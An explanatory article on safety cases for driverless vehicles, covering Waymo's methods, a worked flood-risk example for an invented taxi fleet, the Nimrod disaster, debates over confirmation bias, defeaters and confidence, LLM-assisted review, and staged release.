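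Wagner and Carlan point out that the AMLAS templates only support the claim that a component meets the requirements its designers gave it. If the designers forgot the areas hidden behind parked vans, the component could have a flawless AMLAS argument and the car could still hit someone. York's 2022 SACE method covers the whole system and starts with the operating context and the dangerous scenarios in it. It also requires an argument about what the system does when it is outside that context, which is especially important in an open environment.

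The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework adds the company itself. Wagner and Carlan, who developed it at the consultancy Edge Case Research, divide the top claim into three:

- *Live It Right.* The organisation has a sound safety culture and doesn't set low standards for release on the excuse that later updates will fix the faults.
- *Engineer It Right.* Engineers have identified the hazards and reduced them by following recognised standards. For each hazard, they draw a tree of possible causes and estimate how often each will occur.
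- *Operate It Right.* Restrictions such as avoiding school zones are in force, and the causes occur on the road about as often as the engineers estimated.

To check this, the company attaches *safety performance indicators* to its claims, which are quantities it measures while the cars are in use to see whether each claim still holds. Lagging indicators count harm or near harm, such as crashes. Leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as a sensor failing, so they give results sooner. The framework allows a company to launch before it has enough crash data to prove that its cars are safe, provided that it has other good grounds for expecting low risk and keeps checking them. Launching without that proof is hard to avoid because collecting enough data would take so many miles of driving. But much of the argument concerns procedures, and a company can follow good procedures and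 still build a dangerous car.

A safety case can also build its acceptance criterion into the argument. The top claim then splits directly into two claims, that the system meets a numerical limit with a stated confidence and that its makers have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Both are needed because, for example, the best affordable software might still misread one stop sign in 200, which could exceed the limit.

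The split also shows which claim each piece of evidence supports. Suppose a driverless forklift must not mistake a worker's gesture for permission to proceed more than once in 10,000 gestures. To show this with 99.99% confidence, testers need about 92,000 fresh examples without this mistake. Results from the data engineers used to tune the software support only the claim that the engineers did what was practicable.

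HORIBA MIRA proposes that the manufacturer write a safety case for the vehicle and the operator write another for the specific route or area. A vehicle tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much.

### How Waymo breaks down its top claim

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its safety case but does not include the case itself. The top claim is that Waymo's driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. This claim covers the whole service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance, so it would cover a queue of cars waiting for remote staff during a power cut.

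Waymo divides the hazards into three layers:

- *Architectural* hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot caused by the position of a sensor.
- *Behavioural* hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- *In-service operational* hazards come from the rest of the business, such as an intruder getting into a car.

These layers overlap, and a remedy can belong to a different layer from the hazard. For example, if a parked van blocks the sensors' view, the car can slow down.

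For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria. To check that the behavioural criteria leave no gaps, Favarò and colleagues classify them by five features:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether Waymo's car started the conflict or responded to someone else's action
- whether the car is obeying the law, avoiding a conflict or avoiding a collision
- whether its equipment is working normally
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

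Waymo's comparison with a model of an attentive driver, for instance, covers only how well a fully working car avoids a collision when someone else starts the conflict. It also gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Waymo needs other tests for conflicts that its own car starts and for driving with a broken sensor.

Each criterion then needs support for two sub-claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Waymo writes the argument in a table instead of a diagram, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations, and alternatives that the writers considered and rejected. The last two columns are there to counter the temptation to record only good news.

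The method assumes, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge, that engineers can draw up a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards. That is doubtful in an open environment. The five features don't help much, because none of them describes the surroundings. A company could have a criterion for every combination of them and still have none about floods. Waymo separately assesses whether each test method covers a representative range of situations, but the assessors can only compare that range with situations they know about.

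### A worked fragment: flooded roads

The invented company wants to argue that its 1,000 taxis rarely drive into floods. Its first step is to decide what "rarely" means. If the fleet is to meet the European indicative figure, it may cause 0.2 deaths a year. The company allots a hundredth of this, or 0.002 deaths, to floods. It assumes that one in 100 entries into deep water kills someone, so it can allow 0.2 entries a year. The claim is therefore:

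*The taxis enter water more than 15 centimetres deep no more than once in 250 million miles.*

The context is this city, this version of the software, and 50 million miles a year. Confirming the claim by driving would take 750 million miles without an entry, or 15 years, so the company has to break the claim down into smaller ones.

From flood records and the taxis' usual routes, engineers estimate that taxis with no precautions would come up to deep water 200 times a year. They make three sub-claims about what happens then:

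- *Weather alerts.* In at least 90% of these cases, a flood warning is in force before the taxi would arrive. As evidence, engineers replay ten years of official alerts and rain-gauge readings and compare them with the times at which roads flooded.
- *Route restriction.* When a warning is in force, the taxis' routes avoid at least 95% of the flooded stretches. The evidence is a survey of low-lying roads, simulated routes during past storms, and drills in which every taxi receives a new map within five minutes.
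- *Detection.* A taxi that does come up to deep water stops before entering at least 99.5% of the time. The evidence is 600 test approaches without a failure, some at night, in heavy rain or at top speed. That is enough for 95% confidence.

The detection claim covers stopping as well as noticing, because Waymo's recalled cars noticed the water and drove on. Together, the sub-claims give

entries per year = 200 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) × 0.005 = 0.145

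Taxis reach deep water 20 times a year without a warning and nine times despite one. They enter it about once every seven years, which is within the limit. The company would still have to show that it had not passed up an affordable precaution, such as a better water sensor.

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions about the surroundings:

| Assumption | Part of the argument | Can tests before release confirm it? |
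|---|---|---|
| Future storms bring taxis to deep water no more than 200 times a year | Top claim | No |
| At most one entry in 100 kills someone | Top claim | No |
| Warnings come before the water as often as in past storms | Alerts | No |
| Floods without rain are rare enough to ignore | Alerts | No |
| Water collects where the survey shows low ground, and the drains work as before | Restriction | No |
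| The mobile network keeps working during a storm | Restriction | In part, with drills |
| Test water looks like real flood water to the sensors, even when it is muddy or moving | Detection | In part, by comparison with recordings of real floods |
| The road has enough grip for a taxi to stop before the water | Detection | Yes, for the surfaces tested |
| Water does not rise around a taxi that has stopped | Detection | No |
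| Storms that arrive before the warnings do not also make water harder to detect | The multiplication | No |

No test before release can confirm the seven assumptions marked "No". They concern future weather, changes in the city, or events that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Old records make some of them more plausible, but the next storm may differ from those on record.

In Atlanta, the assumption about warnings failed, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that Waymo's internal triggers also came too late. If the invented company received timely warnings in only half of cases, its taxis would reach deep water 105 times a year and enter it about once every two years. If detection also fell to 98% in these storms, they would enter it about twice a year, ten times the limit.

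Floods can also come from the sea. St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, reported that Waymo was preparing for heavy rain and king tides, which are unusually high tides. A company might copy its flood argument from an inland city to a coastal one and leave out the sea. Safety engineers reuse arguments as templates, with blanks for the details of each system. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that researchers have sometimes tried out such templates only on simple examples, such as part of a safety case for a simplified airbag controller. With a flood template, the main danger is an assumption in the fixed text, because nothing prompts engineers to reconsider it.

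HORIBA MIRA recommends that a vehicle stay safe even if it loses its wireless signals. The flood argument does not meet this standard. Without alerts and new maps, the taxis would have to detect the water themselves in all 200 cases a year, and they would enter deep water once a year. To stay within the limit, they would have to stop in 99.9% of cases, and showing that would take about 3,000 test approaches without a failure.

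After release, the company can monitor some of the assumptions it could not test beforehand. It expects taxis to reach deep water without a warning 20 times a year. If that happened 20 times in the first storm, the company would know that this part of the argument was wrong, perhaps before any taxi had driven into the water. It should also count each time a taxi fails to notice deep water but happens to turn off before reaching it. HORIBA MIRA recommends recording such harmless failures because they reveal faults sooner than crashes do.

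### Hazards that nobody has listed

The company could write its flood argument only because somebody had thought of floods. For hazards nobody has thought of, it can still make claims about how the taxis behave when they meet something strange, how often that happens, and how quickly the company responds.

The safety case might claim, as fallback behaviour, that a taxi slows down when it encounters something it can't identify and stops where it endangers nobody. An outside team could test this claim with objects and events that it keeps secret from the developers. The company's log also provides evidence, because it contains 120 kinds of event that occurred only once, which the software had probably never encountered before. If the taxis handled all 120 without help from the safety driver, the company could be 95% confident that they fail in no more than about 2.5% of such encounters. But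 the running fleet encounters kinds of event missing from the log about 600 times a year, so a 2.5% limit would still allow up to about 15 failures a year.

Stopping can also block traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams in November because they could not get through flooded streets. A taxi that stops at the edge of a flood satisfies the flood claim but may still block an ambulance. The fallback claim therefore needs its own limits on where taxis stop and for how long, and it assumes there is a safe place to stop.

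A claim about the rate of discovery sets a limit on how many new kinds of dangerous situation the fleet finds in a year. Waymo's recalls give a rough real-world rate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records the school bus recall of December 2025. Recalls for floods and freeway construction zones followed, and then the two that Rivers reported in November. That makes at least five recalls in about a year, or roughly one every 40 million miles. Recalls are a crude measure, because a company can combine several faults in one recall or discover a fault long after it first appears. New hazards can also come from the software's response to old ones. Waymo told NHTSA that cars sometimes drove into construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

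The faster a company deals with a hazard, the less often its fleet meets that hazard again in the meantime. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the company restricted its cars on the day of the April flood incident and decided on a recall four days later, but the restriction failed within a month. A claim about response speed should therefore cover the time until a restriction works, which is harder to establish than the time until the company issues one.

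A simple formula connects the three claims:

injuries per year ≈ k × (1 + mT) × h

Here k is the number of new kinds of dangerous situation the fleet finds in a year, m is the number of times a day it meets each kind, T is the number of days the company takes to deal with a kind once found, and h is the chance that an encounter injures someone despite the fallback. The 1 stands for the first encounter, which no response can prevent.

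Suppose the invented fleet finds five such kinds of hazard a year, meets each one every ten days, and injures someone in one encounter in 50. If the company takes 60 days to respond, the fleet meets each kind seven times and injures 0.7 people a year. If it responds in a day, the figure is 0.11. But if the fleet meets each kind only once in ten years, responding in one day rather than 60 makes almost no difference, because the first encounter accounts for nearly all the harm. Protection against hazards that rare has to come almost entirely from how the taxi handles the first encounter.

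## Judging whether the safety case can be believed

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case stating that the Nimrod was safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

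### How the Nimrod case failed

Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and ran into a compartment that contained a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had installed the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The compartment had no fire suppression system.

The safety case listed this danger as Hazard H73. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. According to the Review, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The company then gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

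Several people could have noticed the problems with the Nimrod safety case. The project team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Few people at the Nimrods' base knew the case existed, so the people who wrote it learned nothing from the crews who flew and maintained the aircraft.

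Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if the duct would cause a fatal fire somewhere in the fleet once every 30 years on average, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of flying for 30 years without one.

The Nimrod case was an extreme failure, and a reviewer who had opened the hazard log would have found the hazard. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and write them in-house with help from operators and maintainers.

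### What a reviewer should ask

Haddon-Cave recommends a list of traps compiled by Tim Kelly of York. One trap is a diagram with the claim that engineers have acceptably reduced every identified hazard and a reference to the hazard log, where the position is less simple. A reviewer therefore has to follow the references to the evidence. An audit that checks only whether the company followed its procedures will miss such a discrepancy. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard the same complaint about railway audits years before the Nimrod fire.

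The British military's current manual for air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, contains questions for authors and reviewers. How much did users contribute to the description of how they will use the aircraft? Does current or planned use differ from that description? Which protective measures are weak, and why is the risk acceptable anyway? Have safety reports from the field supported the original judgements? The manual also calls for independent assurance from people free from undue influence by commercial interests, colleagues or superiors.

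A reviewer could ask the invented taxi company similar questions about its flood argument. Staff who retrieve stranded cars may know of an underpass that floods even though the survey shows no low ground there. The weakest protective measure is probably the weather alert, which the company does not control. The reviewer should also watch recordings of the 600 test approaches to see how deep and muddy the water was.

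A reviewer can ask what flood test results would have stopped the company from launching. If none would have, the tests did not inform the decision. *Probative Blindness* examines historical cases in which organisations did safety work and still held false beliefs about safety.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists them as confirmation bias, reliance on assurance after the design is finished, and a tendency to produce paperwork. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, an engineer asked to show that taxis stop for floods may collect successful tests, while one asked to find out how a taxi could enter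 a flood may go straight to a dark underpass.

Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe the work, as in MIL-STD-882, which requires a hazard analysis and other set tasks. In a mailing-list discussion headed *The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that confirmation bias does not affect a required process, because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator (Leveson, 2014). She also doubted that American agencies could find enough people able to judge free-form arguments. To argue that safety cases are not necessary, she cited SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without them.

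To support her argument, Leveson cited a new air traffic control standard that set goals instead of prescribing methods. Many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and checked it. She and her colleagues easily found important cases missing from its analysis, and she said its probabilities had been "pulled from thin air". She concluded that review cannot make a safety argument sound when the methods of analysis are inadequate.

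Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied in the same discussion that any regime is open to bias if the developer supplies the evidence. The Nimrod case supports him, because MIL-STD-882 also requires rating the severity and probability of each hazard, and people who believe an aircraft is safe can follow that process and still rate a fire hazard as tolerable.

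Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case regime for North Sea oil platforms, answers Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that bias is a problem and says the remedy is rigorous challenge by a capable regulator. He also thinks submarines are a poor comparison, since one organisation runs a few similar designs and can write detailed rules for them. Oil platforms vary much more, and so do driverless vehicles.

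Other observers disagree about how serious confirmation bias is. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin reports no systematic bias among the safety case assessors he knows. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a case free of it. Ladkin relies on personal experience, and people rarely notice a bias they share with colleagues.

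Regulators can combine the two approaches. British offshore and railway rules already prescribe much of what a safety case must contain. Prescribed tasks make it harder for a company to skip a step, and an argument shows why the company thinks its steps are enough. Neither provides knowledge of the surroundings, such as the areas that parked vans hide.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her claim. Leveson also points out that Britain's good record on workplace safety began at least a century before safety cases did, so the record does not prove that safety cases reduce accidents.

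In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", even though they work at York, where GSN originated. They found that the main study of effectiveness relied entirely on published literature and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own practices. They describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that the effectiveness of most other safety activities is also unproven, so it is more useful to compare a safety case with whatever else the company could do with the same money.

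Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review dealt with perceived benefits, so it is evidence that people found safety cases useful, but it provides little evidence about accidents.

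Accident statistics are unlikely to resolve the dispute soon. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every ten years, and safety cases halve that rate. Over the 20 years after their introduction, the expected number of disasters would be one instead of two. The industry would still have a 26% chance of two or more, and without safety cases it would have had a 41% chance of one or none. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases together with other reforms, as Britain did after Piper Alpha, which makes their separate effect even harder to detect.

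Testing the reviewers would be quicker. An experimenter could plant 20 known flaws in a safety case and count how many a review team finds. If the team found 12, its detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If it also found nine genuine flaws, the case would probably have contained about 15, leaving about six unfound. This assumes that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful, because an experimenter can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of.

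### Looking for reasons to doubt

A more direct answer to confirmation bias is to make doubt part of the method. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from one to the other. The flood argument claims that a taxi stops before deep water at least 99.5% of the time, and each kind of doubt could apply to it:

- *Doubt about the claim.* During a trial in a storm, taxis failed to stop in three approaches out of 100. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls this a rebutting defeater, since it is a reason to believe that the claim is false.
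- *Doubt about the evidence.* A depth gauge was faulty, and the water in some of the 600 tests was only five centimetres deep.
- *Doubt about the step.* The tests were genuine, but they used clear, still water, and floods are often muddy and moving. This is an undercutting defeater. The claim may be true, but the tests no longer give a good reason to believe it.

*Eliminative argumentation* builds the whole case in this way. Engineers state a claim, list the reasons it might be false, and look for evidence that removes each one. Confidence is supposed to grow as they do so. Suppose the company runs 600 more tests to address the doubt about muddy water, and the taxis fail six of them. If they failed at that rate in every flood, they would enter deep water about 0.29 times a year, above the company's limit of 0.2. The company would have to improve the sensors or slow the taxis down, so looking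 for doubts would have made the taxis safer as well as improving the argument.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that Goodenough and colleagues proposed for scoring an assurance case. They write the number of resolved defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) beside the total, so 8|10 means that eight of ten are resolved. They call this score a Baconian probability, but it is not a probability, and the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

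The score also depends on how engineers divide up their doubts. The flood argument had ten assumptions, and tests before release could fully confirm only the one about the road's grip. If each unconfirmed assumption counts as an unresolved defeater, the score is 1|10. If the company splits the doubt about grip into ten, one for each type of road surface, the score becomes 10|19, although nobody has learned anything. The list of unresolved doubts is more useful to a reviewer than the score.

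In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combine a positive argument with a search for doubts. They developed the method partly because they had seen existing safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. They examine a case from three perspectives.

In the positive perspective, engineers try to make each step deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be too. The flood calculation meets this standard once its assumptions are written out, including that late warnings and poor detection do not occur together. All remaining doubt is then about the assumptions and the evidence, so a reviewer knows where to look for it.

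Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to judge how strongly evidence supports a claim. A simple one divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Taxis that fail to stop once in 1,000 approaches have a 55% chance of passing 600 tests without a failure. For taxis that fail once in 100, the chance is 0.24%, so a clean result is about 230 times as likely with the better taxis. By contrast, 30 years without a Nimrod fire was only 2.7 times as likely if the duct was harmless as if it caused a fire every 30 years on average.

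In the negative perspective, reviewers look for defeaters and may write a *counter-case*, an argument that the system is unsafe, so someone has the job of finding the dark underpass. The residual perspective covers doubts that nobody has been able to resolve. Somebody must openly accept these before the case is complete. The ministry's officials would have found this awkward if they had needed to sign a list that included H73.

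Assurance 2.0 makes considering doubts part of the procedure, but a company can still carry out the procedure badly. A reviewer who works for the company may write a weak counter-case, and managers may accept residual doubts as casually as the ministry accepted the Nimrod case.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might like a single figure for how far to trust a case. Suppose reviewers of the flood argument judge each of its ten assumptions 95% likely to be true. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

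0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To be 95% sure of all ten parts, the reviewers would have to be about 99.5% sure of each. They can therefore be confident in every part of a long argument and still have good reason to doubt the whole.

The assumptions may not be independent, since one exceptional storm could delay the warnings, block the drains and bring down the mobile network. Without knowing how the assumptions are related, the reviewers can say only that the probability of all ten being true is between 50% and 95%. A false assumption also does not always make the taxis unsafe. If warnings came in time in 89% of cases instead of 90%, the taxis would still meet the company's limit.

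Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations that combine reviewers' judgements about each part of a case into a figure for confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that proponents seldom tested their methods with controlled experiments or historical data, and usually offered an example whose result looked plausible. They showed that the methods could also give implausible results.

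Suppose a method averages confidence across ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the system to be safe. If reviewers are 99% sure of nine and know that the tenth is false, the average is 89%, even though the top claim has no support. Reviewers could easily spot the false sub-claim in a list of ten, but they could miss it in a case with hundreds.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that no single measurement can capture confidence. Rough numbers can still show how much a doubt matters. If the flood argument is right, the taxis enter deep water 0.145 times a year. If it is wrong, they might do so 2.1 times a year, for example because warnings are late in half of all cases and detection falls to 98%. On these figures, a reviewer who is 60% sure of the argument should expect 0.93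 entries a year, nearly five times the limit, and most of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The reviewer would have to be about 97% sure to expect only 0.2. These percentages are judgements, so they are better for deciding which doubt to investigate next than whether to approve the taxis.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Researchers have used language models to draft safety cases, look for defeaters and, more recently, review finished cases. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposed using the models to find defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) judged such efforts to be limited so far, including those that keep a person involved, and offered developers and reviewers a checklist of defeaters drawn from real cases.

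A language model can suggest hundreds of doubts in minutes, but somebody then has to decide which ones matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about judging these suggestions automatically, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and tracking defeaters. Suppose a model suggests 200 doubts about the flood argument, an engineer spends half an hour on each, and one in ten is worth pursuing. The company pays for 100 hours of work and gets 20 useful doubts, which would be well worth the money if one of them was about muddy water.

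To test a model's value as a reviewer, evaluators could plant flaws in unpublished safety cases, then record what share of the flaws the model finds and what share of its warnings are false. Counting its plausible suggestions is a poor substitute. The cases should be unpublished because a model may have read about a famous failure, such as the Nimrod's, and could recall that flaw without being able to find a new one.

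Automated logic can do part of the review more predictably. The 2024 paper on semantic analysis uses a reasoning program to examine Assurance 2.0 cases. Such a program could detect, for instance, that one branch of an argument relies on the mobile network while another assumes the network has failed. It would miss that the test water was too clear unless someone had recorded it.

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that this benefit could disappear if a language model did the writing. The Nimrod Review criticised the project team for having "outsourced its thinking" to contractors, and a company could do the same with a language model at far lower cost. If the same model also reviewed the case, it might well miss its own omissions.

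### Can a list of doubts be complete?

Assurance 2.0 requires belief in a safety case to be, for practical purposes, *indefeasible*, meaning that reviewers have considered the possible objections so thoroughly that no new information would change their judgement. Reviewers can come close to this for a small program with a fixed set of inputs. But in an open environment, such as public roads, new information keeps arriving, and a doubt may concern something that did not exist at the time of the review.

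To estimate how many doubts they have missed, reviewers can use a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams examine the taxi company's case separately. One finds 24 serious doubts and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's doubts. If it also found half of all the doubts, its 20 imply a total of 40. The teams found 32 between them, so about eight remain.

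The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Teams with similar training tend to find and miss the same doubts, which makes the estimate too low. Two teams with identical habits would produce identical lists, and the formula would give zero missing doubts. It helps to choose people with different experience, such as an ambulance driver, a drainage engineer and a software tester. Even then, the method counts only doubts that somebody could have raised at the time.

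A company that reports it has resolved every defeater has therefore resolved only the defeaters on its list. A reviewer can accept such a case only if the argument also allows for doubts missing from that list. One way is to leave room for them in the acceptance criterion. If the invented company reserves half of its allowance of 0.2 deaths a year for kinds of event it has never recorded, no more than one in 6,000 of those encounters may be fatal, half the earlier limit of one in 3,000.

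The reviewer can also ask the company to write down, before launch, which observations would show that each claim is false. If the company cannot name one for a claim, nobody will be able to tell from road data that the claim has failed.

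## Approving a release and watching it in use

Even a careful review of a safety case leaves doubts, and somebody has to decide whether the taxis may carry passengers despite them. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that traditional safety engineering expects the first unit sold to be safe enough for full production. They doubt that makers of self-driving cars can show this with a practical amount of testing. They would allow a release if its expected safety is acceptable and the makers can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly.

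### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether to approve a release. It reviews each release against twelve criteria. Six concern how the car drives, five concern whether engineers have found and dealt with faults, and one concerns the service once it is running.

| Concern | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
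|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How the software compares with a model of an attentive driver when someone else starts the conflict |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, get stranded or delay other people |
| Driving | Rules of the road | How often cars break the traffic rules that Waymo treats as priorities |
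| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High severity | Performance where a bad injury is foreseeable, and how fast engineers discover new situations of this kind |
| Faults | System safety | Whether analysts have traced the causes of hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Faults | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
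| Faults | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Faults | Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
| Faults | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every risk above "very low" and resolved it on time |
| Use | Field safety | Whether staff watch for new risks and act on them, if necessary by suspending service |

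Each criterion has an owner inside the company, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior staff uses the reports to make a recommendation, and an internal Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, so nobody should be able to lower a target after seeing the results.

At Waymo, the board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than adding them up, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet combine such different sources of risk into one figure. No criterion has formal priority, although single events have blocked releases. Favarò and colleagues also write that one failing indicator rarely makes the risk unreasonable, which implies that a release can miss a target and still be approved. Koopman's scheme of separate thresholds would not allow such a release.

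They publish no targets. They think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely what to measure. Until then, an outsider can check that the list covers a subject, such as delays to ambulances, and can compare the fleet's later crash record with that of human drivers, but can't tell how strict a target was, whether the release met it, or, if it didn't, what persuaded the board to approve the release. Two companies could use the same twelve criteria even if one tolerates an illegal pass of a school bus in every 100 encounters and the other tolerates one in every 100,000. A regulator could check much of this without making anything public by requiring the company to file its targets before each review and its results afterwards.

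### Releasing in stages

When the board approves a release, it also caps the fleet's mileage, divides the miles among cities, and sets how quickly cars receive the new software. It can exclude conditions in which it has less confidence, such as dense fog.

Suppose the invented company has driven 3 million miles in its new city, with nobody behind the wheel and no crash that seriously injured anyone. By the zero-failure formula, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one such crash per million miles. If the next stage is 500,000 miles long, the expected number of serious crashes at that upper bound is

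500,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 0.5

The true expected number is probably lower. Even at the bound, there is a 61% chance of no serious crash during the stage.

Waymo's human benchmark is about one serious crash every 4.7 million miles, so by ruling out a rate of one per million, the company has shown only that its taxis are less than five times as dangerous as human drivers. To rule out the human rate, it needs 14 million miles without a serious crash. If each stage is a sixth as long as all the driving before it, and none of that driving includes a serious crash, Waymo will reach that total after ten stages. Staging limits how many people a bad release can hurt before anyone notices, but it does not produce the evidence any sooner.

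Releasing 100 taxis rather than all 1,000 also gives engineers time to notice problems and investigate near misses before the next expansion. The 100 taxis would take five weeks to drive 500,000 miles, while all 1,000 would take under four days.

A stage can reveal only the problems that occur during it. Taxis in a first stage that starts in July would meet no school buses, and 100 taxis would not have produced the queue for remote help that formed during San Francisco's power cut. A company also should not move to the next stage early because its safety drivers are taking over less often each month. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues against extrapolating such trends to make safety decisions.

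### Confidence from past safe operation

The 95% bound leaves out what the company knew before the taxis went out. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the conservative Bayesian approach to combine that earlier evidence with the record of safe driving. It formalises many companies' practice of running a system on a small scale and expanding if nothing goes wrong.

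In a simplified version, an assessor who has read the safety case is 90% sure that a release contains no new fault that could seriously injure someone. There is then a 10% chance that it does contain one, which injures people at an unknown rate of λ per mile. After n miles without such an injury, the chance of at least one in the next m miles is

0.1 e^(−λn) (1 − e^(−λm)) / (0.9 + 0.1 e^(−λn))

The assessor does not know λ, so they use the value that gives the worst result. This value lies between the extremes, because a frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one will probably not cause an injury in the next stage. After 3 million clean miles, the worst case is a fault that injures someone about once every 3 million miles, and the chance of an injury in the next 500,000 miles is at most 0.6%. If the company instead drove another 3 million miles in one step, the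 limit would be 2.6%. Before the taxis had driven at all, the limit was 10%.

These limits are much lower than the earlier calculation suggests because the assessor began 90% sure, and that belief may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment before operation was badly mistaken. Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of new, certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% crash once in 100. The risk of a crash when flying on a brand-new model is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. After 1,000 flights without a crash, the risk falls to about one in 7 million, because a model of the bad kind would almost certainly have crashed by then.

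Like the earlier mileage formulas, this one assumes unchanged conditions and independent failures. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider independence an approximation at best, since a car's successive decisions can be related. Other researchers have extended the method to software that changes, but an assessor then needs reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

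Salako and Muhammad also show that records without enough detail can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, a log might record that a safety monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, but not what kind they were. They could have been needless interventions, which made the ride uncomfortable, or failures to intervene, which could have killed someone.

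### Indicators and rules for stopping

A company that tracks safety performance indicators on the road also needs to know what levels would make it stop. Before launch, it can set a limit for each indicator and write down what it will do if the fleet exceeds it.

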